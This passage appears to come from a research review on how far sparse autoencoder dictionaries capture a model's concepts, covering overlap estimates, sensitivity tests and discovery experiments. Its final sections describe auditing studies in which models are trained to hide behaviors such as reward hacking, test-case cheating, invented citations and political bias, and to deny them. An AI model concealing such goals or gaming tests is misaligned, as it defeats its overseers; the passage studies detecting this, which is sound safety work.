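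*Mark-Evaluate* (2020) uses this formula, known as the Petersen estimator, to evaluate machine-generated text. No published study seems to apply it to SAE dictionaries, but the calculation requires only an overlap figure. The table includes a result from *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), in which Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 dictionaries for GPT-2 with different seeds.

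| Source of the overlap | Model | Latents | Average overlap | Implied number of concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leask and colleagues | GPT-2 | 1,536 | 94% | 1,600 |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 16,384 | 75% | 22,000 |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M | 32,768 | 42% | 78,000 |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama-3.1-8B | 131,072 | 30% | 437,000 |

These estimates can't be taken literally. The two for GPT-2 come from neighboring layers, yet one is more than 13 times the other. The types of SAE and the matching rules also differ, but a sound estimate shouldn't depend so heavily on the number of latents, which researchers choose and which doesn't affect how many concepts the model has.

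### Why overlap overstates coverage

The formula assumes that every concept is equally easy to catch. Let q be the chance that a training run recovers a given concept. If runs are independent and every latent stands for a real concept, the expected overlap is about mean(q²) / mean(q), while true coverage is mean(q). The difference is

overlap − coverage = Var(q) / mean(q).

This has the same form as the gap for labeled lists, with a second dictionary in place of the list. A variance can't be negative, so unequal catchability always makes the estimate of coverage too high and the estimate of the number of concepts too low.

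In the earlier example, a dictionary recovers 1,000 common concepts 80% of the time and 9,000 rare ones 20% of the time. Each dictionary therefore contains 2,600 concepts, and two dictionaries share 640 + 360 = 1,000. This gives an estimated population of 6,760 concepts, when the true number is 10,000, and an estimated coverage of 38%, when the true coverage is 26%. The coverage estimate is still much closer than the 74% from the list of mostly common concepts.

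The method cannot detect concepts that no run recovers. If the model had another 50,000 such concepts, true coverage would be about 4%, but the overlap would still be 38%. In the simplest version of the allocation theory, any two ideal dictionaries of the same size would be identical, so the estimated number of concepts would equal the number of latents, regardless of how many concepts the model had. Something similar may explain why the small GPT-2 dictionaries gave such a low estimate.

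The runs aren't independent either. Paulo and Belrose, Lim and colleagues, and Gerasimov and colleagues all gave their runs the same data in the same order. *SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching* reports that changing the dataset affected the learned latents more than changing the seed did. Concepts that happen to be scarce in the shared data are hard for every run to find, which again makes the estimate too low. Training each dictionary on a different sample of text would reduce this problem.

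### Whether the unmatched latents are real concepts

Latents that are artifacts of one run, by contrast, make the estimate too high. Suppose 4,000 of the 10,000 latents in each dictionary are artifacts that never recur. The dictionaries still share 3,000 of their remaining 6,000 latents, so the estimate falls from 33,000 concepts to 12,000. If all 7,000 unshared latents in each dictionary are artifacts, the estimate falls to 3,000 concepts, all of which are in both dictionaries.

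More runs don't settle the matter. Paulo and Belrose trained nine dictionaries for Pythia-160M. If every latent had the same, independent 42% chance of a match in each other run, only 0.58⁸, or about 1%, of a dictionary's latents would have no match in any of the other eight. The actual figure was about 35%, so the ninth dictionary still added more than 11,000 latents that none of the others had. These could be concepts that runs rarely find, artifacts or a mixture.

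Ecologists have estimators that allow for some species being easier to catch than others. One of the best known, the subject of *Convergence of Chao Unseen Species Estimator* (2020), estimates the number of unseen species from the numbers seen exactly once and exactly twice. It would not solve the problem here, because every artifact would look like a species seen once and inflate the estimate.

Gerasimov and colleagues examined the unmatched latents. In their main setting, 52% of a dictionary's latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in 5% or fewer. The unstable latents fired less than half as often on average as the stable ones, and their descriptions tended to be about spelling, such as words that begin with "Tor". Removing unstable latents damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers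 removed four times as many unstable latents.

The directions of the unstable latents, however, lay in much the same region of activation space from run to run, which suggests that each run divides the region differently. The researchers reproduced this with 100 planted concepts, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Latents for those 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time and matched the planted directions poorly, while latents for the other 80 reappeared in almost every run. An evaluator counting unmatched latents would treat each new way of dividing the plane as a set of new concepts. Gerasimov and colleagues caution that this may not explain every unstable latent in a real model.

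A match is better evidence that two runs found the same thing. In Lim and colleagues' dictionaries with 64 or 128 active latents, matched latents fired on nearly the same tokens. The median correlation was 0.90 for matched latents and at most 0.03 for the next most similar latent. As Lamsiyah and colleagues point out, recurrence still doesn't show what a latent means.

Lim and colleagues also tested what predicts whether a latent will recur. Firing frequency alone had an AUC of only 0.61, compared with 0.82 for how closely a latent's nearest neighbors point in its direction. Latents with closer neighbors were more likely to recur, contrary to what the researchers had expected. Sorting latents by frequency would therefore remove only part of the difference in catchability. Frequency may matter more for the rarest latents, which the study excluded.

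The unstable latents seem to have almost no effect on labeled test scores. Gerasimov and colleagues built a dictionary from the latents that recurred most often across runs and trained it briefly. It scored 0.673 on SAEBench's one-latent sparse probing, compared with 0.656 for an ordinary dictionary, a difference within the noise that Chanin measured for that test. Yet some of the less reproducible latents it replaced may represent concepts that another run would miss.

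### Testing latents on fresh examples

Evaluators can measure how well each latent detects its own concept instead of counting latents. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) gave a language model 15 passages on which a latent fired and had it write ten similar ones. The latent's sensitivity is the share of the new passages on which it fires. The language model never sees a description of the latent, so the test avoids the bad descriptions that lowered AxBench's scores.

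Tian and colleagues drew 10,000 latents at random from a Gemma Scope dictionary of a million, and 2,061 of them were suitable for the test. Most of these did well. Of the 1,347 that also scored at least 0.9 for interpretability, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. To check whether the passages were at fault, people compared some of the failed passages with real examples, without knowing which were which. They judged 79% of the failed passages and 83% of the real examples indistinguishable from the latent's usual examples.

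These latents are close to a random sample of the dictionary's own concepts, chosen without using a human list. Their good results suggest that many failures on labeled concepts occur because latents don't match human categories, and fewer because latents fire erratically. However, this test is easier than a labeled one because the new passages resemble those on which the latent already fires. For example, the "living room" latent that worked poorly in French might pass if all its examples were in English.

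The sample is also not fully random. Tian and colleagues dropped latents that had fewer than 15 examples in two million tokens or that often failed to fire on shortened versions of their own examples. These rules excluded 79% of the latents in the million-latent dictionaries and 51% in the 65,000-latent ones. The excluded latents include the rarest, which may be the most likely to represent concepts nobody has listed.

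Tian and colleagues compared seven SAE designs and found that average sensitivity fell in all of them as dictionaries grew. Absorption is one likely cause. A dictionary with perfect sensitivity could still have very low coverage, because the test leaves out any concept that has no latent.

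## Discovery tests with concepts withheld from the dictionary or the investigator

To count the concepts that a dictionary lacks, someone has to know concepts that the dictionary's user does not. Several groups have therefore hidden known concepts and tested whether SAEs reveal them. Some hid only the labels, while one study left every example of a concept out of the dictionary's training data. Others hid the concept from the investigator, which comes closest to a real search for unknown concepts.

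### Hidden labels

In *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025) want to help biologists find visual traits that nobody has catalogued. They can't score a search for such traits, so they tested whether SAEs rediscover known ones. They argue that if latents align well with known concepts, the same procedure is promising where no ground truth exists. This again uses labeled concepts to draw a conclusion about unknown ones, but it starts from success on the labeled concepts instead of failure.

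They trained dictionaries of 16,384 latents on DINOv3, an image model that produces an activation vector for each of 256 patches of a photograph. They tested the dictionaries on ADE20K, a separate collection in which annotators have marked the objects. For each of its 151 classes, such as person or toilet, they used the labels to find the latent that best predicted which patches belonged to the class. They counted the class as covered if that latent had an average precision of at least 0.3. Average precision summarizes precision over all levels of recall, so a latent with a precision of 0.3 at every level would just pass. A random ranking would score about 0.01 for a class that fills 1% of the patches.

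| Method | Share of classes covered |
|---|---|
| k-means, which sorts activations into clusters | 2.6% |
| PCA, which finds the directions of greatest variation | 7.9% |
| SemiNMF, which adds up non-negative amounts of learned directions | 7.9% |
| Standard SAE | 26.4% |
| Matryoshka SAE | 40.5% |
| Matryoshka SAE with TopK | 57.6% |

At the study's stated threshold for coverage, the standard SAE missed 111 classes and the best variant missed 64.

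The comparison with PCA was uneven because each class could be matched to any of 16,384 SAE directions but only 256 PCA directions. The extra candidates can't explain the whole difference, because k-means also had 16,384 clusters and covered the fewest classes. An untrained SAE of the same size would have tested more directly for chance matches.

Coverage also depended on the model and the layer. The best SAE design covered only 9.2% of the classes on another image model. Within DINOv3, Matryoshka SAEs' coverage rose from 7.9% at layer 14 to 38.4% at layer 22. Some misses may therefore reflect how a model represents the classes at a given layer, not only a weakness of the dictionary.

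Beattie and colleagues trained SAEs on about 56,000 images of fish and looked for ten body parts that annotators had marked in other images. The dictionary covered seven of the ten. Even if the ten body parts were a random sample of anatomical concepts, the 95% interval for the share covered would run from 35% to 93%.

Body parts that filled more patches had higher average precision. The researchers conclude that work on rare structures may need more data, targeted sampling or new algorithms. The precision result also weakens their inference from success with known body parts to uncatalogued traits, because those traits are probably smaller or rarer than heads and fins.

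### Why a hidden label differs from an unanticipated concept

Withholding labels from a training method that never uses them does not change the dictionary it produces. Beattie and colleagues, who test their dictionaries with one-latent sparse probing on photographs, would have trained the same dictionaries with access to the ADE20K labels.

After training SAEs with many different settings, the researchers did use labels from part of ADE20K to choose an SAE and a layer, and to choose a latent for each class. Someone looking for an unknown trait has no labels for it, so they can't make these choices the same way or check which of the 16,384 latents matches it best.

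A concept is unanticipated only if the people who choose the settings and inspect the latents do not have it in mind. Beattie and colleagues came closer to this with *Heliconius* butterflies. Two species have evolved to look almost identical, and biologists have found subtle traits that tell them apart. The researchers trained SAEs on about 25,000 butterfly images and took three pairs of look-alike subspecies. They ranked the latents by

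selectivity = 2 × |A − 0.5|,

where A is the AUC for telling the two subspecies apart by a latent's highest activation on each image. A latent that ranks a random image of one subspecies above a random image of the other 95% of the time has a selectivity of 0.9. So does one that does this 5% of the time, because it separates them equally well in the other direction.

This ranking uses subspecies labels but no trait labels. In all three pairs, the top latent matched a known diagnostic trait: the fringe of the hindwing, the shape of its rays, or the position of a red patch on the forewing. One latent also revealed a labeling error, since the image that activated it most strongly for one species actually showed a member of the other.

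A co-author who knows the butterflies inspected the five highest-ranked latents for each pair and recognized known traits in three to five of them. Any others could be flawed or could represent traits that biologists haven't described, but both count as failures in a rediscovery test. The researchers also don't report how many known traits had no highly ranked latent, so readers can't estimate how many the method missed. They present the experiment as a check on the method and leave the discovery of new phenomena to future work.

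### A class missing from the training data

*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* describes a stricter test on the ten classes of Imagenette, one of which is the tench, a freshwater fish. The researchers trained the SAEs without any tench photographs, then brought the photographs back and looked for latents that could detect them. They didn't change the image model that supplied the activations, so it could still represent a tench.

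To detect a class, they ranked the latents by their individual F1 and required the best few to fire together, trying groups of up to 20. The best F1 scores for tench were:

| SAE | Tench in the training data | Tench left out |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.98, with a single latent | 0.80, with the best combination |
| ReLU | 0.87 | 0.74 |

With tench left out, nearly every photograph the ReLU combination selected showed a tench (precision 0.94), but it missed about four in ten tench photographs (recall 0.61).

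Error rates for detecting the other nine classes changed by at most about one percentage point. An evaluator with labels for only those nine would have given the two TopK dictionaries almost the same score, even though one had a nearly perfect latent for tench and the other had at best a patchy combination of latents. So recovery of an unlisted concept can get much worse while the labeled score barely changes.

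The researchers needed labels to find the surviving combination, so it would not have helped someone who was unaware of the tench. The paper suggests that an unusually low score for one concept, while scores for the others remain stable, could indicate that the concept is new. But calculating that score requires labeled examples of the concept.

The results also cover only one class, tench, which is the easiest of the ten to separate with a flat boundary. Its error on the original activations is about one in 100,000. The results could be quite different for a concept that overlaps with others.

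Investigators can look at combinations without labels, as the same paper does with SAEs for Gemma-2-2B. The researchers took the tokens on which two latents both fired and asked a language model to write a rule describing them. The rule fitted well for 31% of the pairs examined, but few of these combinations matched any single latent. For instance, a latent for forms of "add" and another for verbs about sorting overlapped on words for adding, inserting and deleting. The 31% may be too high, because the samples used to score the rules favored broad rules. A dictionary of 65,536 latents also has about two billion pairs, so investigators need a way to choose which to inspect.

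### Concepts that predict an outcome

In *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts in a text that predict an outcome, such as how many people click on a headline. Peng and colleagues cite this study in favor of using SAEs for discovery, but it did not deliberately withhold any concepts, because nobody knew all the concepts that predict the outcome. The method trains an SAE on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that summarize whole texts. A regression then selects a few latents that predict the outcome, and a language model describes each one, with each description serving as a hypothesis.

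A description can be a poor guide to its latent, and Movva and colleagues prove a limit on how much this costs. Let S(latent) be the difference in average outcome between texts on which the latent fires and texts on which it doesn't. Let S(description) be the same difference between texts that fit the description and texts that don't. If outcomes lie between 0 and 1, then

S(description) ≥ S(latent) − (1 − m)/n.

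Here m is the smaller of the precision and recall between the description and the latent, and n is the smaller of two shares: the texts on which the latent doesn't fire and the texts that don't fit the description. Suppose a latent separates outcomes by 0.30, precision and recall are both 0.85, and the latent fires on 5% of texts. Replacing the latent with its description then reduces the separation by at most 0.15/0.95, or about 0.16, so the description separates outcomes by at least 0.14. The guarantee requires a predictive latent, so it doesn't cover a concept that has no latent.

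Movva and colleagues applied the method to data on headline clicks, the party of speakers in Congress, and restaurant ratings. Of its 60 hypotheses, 45 were statistically significant, while none of the three baseline methods produced more than 24 significant hypotheses. The SAEs also led to predictors that other researchers had not reported in earlier detailed analyses of two of these datasets, which is good evidence that the method found unanticipated concepts.

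The 15 hypotheses that failed were false leads. Misses can be seen only in three synthetic tasks, where the researchers knew the correct answers. On those tasks, the SAE method's F1 was at least 0.06 higher than any baseline's. However, the method trains a new SAE for each dataset, so the synthetic scores and the discoveries in real data come from different dictionaries.

### Differences and patterns in text

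*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) used the same dictionary for both known and unknown answers. The company Goodfire had trained it on chat conversations, at layer 50 of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Jiang and colleagues run each text through Llama, whether a person or another model wrote it, and record each latent's highest activation. They can then compare collections of texts by how often each latent fires.

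They first compared texts with known differences: film descriptions from different genres and answers that a model had written in different tones. A language model judged whether the five latents with the largest differences matched the true difference, giving 1 for the same concept, 0.5 for a related one and 0 otherwise. The scores averaged 0.75 for genre and 0.8 for tone. The dictionary also matched or beat standard methods at finding texts with a given property. For the query "model stuck in repetitive loop", ordinary embeddings returned a text about loops, while the dictionary returned a text that repeated itself.

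The researchers then hid ten artificial texts among 990 others. Some combined Croatian with many emojis, some explained baseball in slang, and some argued for conservative economics in an academic tone. The researchers found all of these combinations by looking for pairs of latents that often fired together despite having unrelated descriptions. A language model that read the same collection in ten shuffled orders found them in only some of those orders.

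The most striking find came from training data for Tulu 3, an open chat model. Latents for mathematics, lists and formulas in the questions tended to occur with a latent for hope in the answers, because many solutions ended with "I hope it is correct". Tulu had learned to use the phrase, and could do so even when answering coding questions if the problem had several parts and a named character. The language-model baseline did not find this pattern.

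Whether a concept counts as unanticipated depends on the investigator. The phrase was new to these investigators, but the developers of Tulu had asked for it in the instructions they used to generate the solutions. The developers may not have intended the model to learn it.

In comparisons of real models, the SAE found differences that were larger on average than those from two language-model baselines. Grok-4, for example, clarified ambiguous questions more often than nine other models did. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, object to the measure behind this comparison. It equals

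frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1),

where frequency is how often the behavior appears in either model's answer, and accuracy is how often it appears in the predicted one. A behavior that appears in 10% of cases and always in the right model scores 0.10. So does one that appears in every case but in the right model only 55% of the time, which is hardly a useful finding.

Kempf and colleagues measured frequency and accuracy separately and compared an adapted version of the SAE method with an improved language-model baseline. The two did about equally well on both measures, but the SAE method's findings were more literal. When a new version of a Gemini model began to use more tables, the baseline reported more tables, while the SAE method reported more pipe and hyphen characters.

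Two of their comparisons involved models with a planted behavior. Both methods detected that one model gave harmful advice. Only the baseline detected that the same model's answers were about one-seventh as long as the original's, averaging 68 tokens instead of 496. Answer length is easy to name and measure, but the SAE method relies on which latents fire, and perhaps none of them tracks the length of a whole answer.

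The other model had learned to assume that its user was a woman, and both methods missed this. The researchers found that the assumption never appeared explicitly in the answers, partly because few of the prompts gave the model a reason to express it. This failure isn't evidence about the dictionary, since even a perfect one could not have found the assumption in text that lacked it. Kempf and colleagues note that their framework can score only the differences a method reports, so nobody knows how many differences both methods missed in the Gemini comparison.

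### Hidden behaviors

In an auditing game, investigators know that a model has a hidden behavior or goal but not what it is. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 game in which three of four human teams discovered a model's hidden objective of reward hacking, which means earning high scores in unintended ways. Marks noted that semantic search was a good baseline in that game, so the success wasn't specific to SAEs. A game with one hidden goal also can't show what share of hidden goals a tool would find, and the same people can't play it again once they know the answer.

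Sheshadri and colleagues dealt with both problems by using 14 behaviors and an AI agent as the investigator. The behaviors include subtly favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions and inventing citations about AI safety. The researchers trained four versions of Llama 3.3 70B for each behavior, 56 in all. The four versions differ in how the researchers taught the behavior and how they trained the model not to admit it.

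The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, questions a model and then makes ten guesses about what the model is hiding. A run succeeds if any guess is right. The researchers did 16 runs for each model and each tool and counted every failure.

With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which had the model continue many varied raw texts, raised this to 58.0%. The SAE tool gave the agent a list of latents that were active on 50 general prompts, after a language model had removed those that seemed incoherent or merely syntactic. It helped little with any of the four types of model.

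The SAE helped noticeably in one case, where some models were skeptical of AI regulation whenever a conversation turned to specific laws. The agent found this in one of 16 runs with chat alone, and in eight when it could see latents related to regulation and criticism of government. The agent did better with other tools, succeeding in 14 runs with activation oracles (language models trained to describe activations in words) and in 15 with two of the text-generation tools.

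Another case shows that a failed run doesn't necessarily mean the dictionary lacks the concept. Some models cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only for the test cases. The SAE tool listed a latent for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which was a useful clue. The agent asked general questions about puzzles and code instead of testing for this kind of cheating, and missed the behavior.

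A low success rate can therefore have several causes. The dictionary may have no suitable latent, the general prompts may not activate it, the filter may remove it, or the agent may ignore it. Sheshadri and colleagues also developed tests that judge, without using the agent, whether a tool's output contains good evidence. Tools that did well in those tests often failed to improve the agent's results.

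The SAE may also have been a poor choice for this task. It is the same Goodfire dictionary that Jiang and colleagues used, and Goodfire trained it on the original Llama, before anyone had added the hidden behaviors. If the extra training created new concepts, the dictionary was trained without them, just as the Imagenette dictionary was trained without tench images. Jiang and colleagues found descriptions for only 61,521 of its 65,536 latents and suggest that the gap may exist because Goodfire had removed many latents for harmful concepts, some of which an auditor might well have wanted.

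The agent didn't know the 14 behaviors, but the benchmark's designers did, and they could describe each in a sentence. A model-native concept with no ready description would be very hard to plant this way. The benchmark also provides at most 14 independent tests, however many times the agent runs, because the four models for each behavior share the same concept.

### Whether labeled scores predict discovery

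All the tests that count missed concepts use concepts that somebody had already anticipated. Discoveries such as the new predictors in Movva and colleagues' data don't show how many concepts were missed. Researchers could still check whether dictionaries that do well on labeled concepts also do well in searches, but they would need to score the same dictionaries on both.

| Study | Misses that can be counted | Labeled score for the same dictionary |
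|---|---|---|
| Beattie and colleagues, ADE20K | 151 classes | The test is itself a labeled test |
| Beattie and colleagues, butterflies | None | None reported |
| *A Geometric View*, tench | One class | Yes, on the other nine classes |
| Movva and colleagues, real datasets | None | No, the synthetic tasks used other dictionaries |
| Jiang and colleagues | Planted patterns only | Yes, on genre, tone and retrieval |
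| Kempf and colleagues | Two planted behaviors | None reported |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | 14 behaviors | Yes, from Jiang and colleagues |

Goodfire's dictionary has the most complete record. It did well on known differences and found planted patterns and a trigger phrase in text, but it gave an auditing agent little help. Its labeled scores would have predicted its success in the text searches but not its weak results in the audits. One likely reason is that the text contained the patterns Jiang and colleagues were looking for, while the agent had to infer a behavior from latents that fired on general prompts. One dictionary isn't enough to show whether better labeled scores go with more discoveries.

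If the true correlation were 0.5, researchers would need about 30 dictionaries to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Karvonen and colleagues have already scored more than 200 on labeled concepts, but for models other than the one in AuditBench. Repeating the full audit for 30 dictionaries would take nearly 27,000 runs of the agent, since each tool requires 56 × 16 = 896. Tests that skip the agent would take much less computation and fit the question better, because they measure what the dictionary reveals, whether or not an agent makes good use of it.
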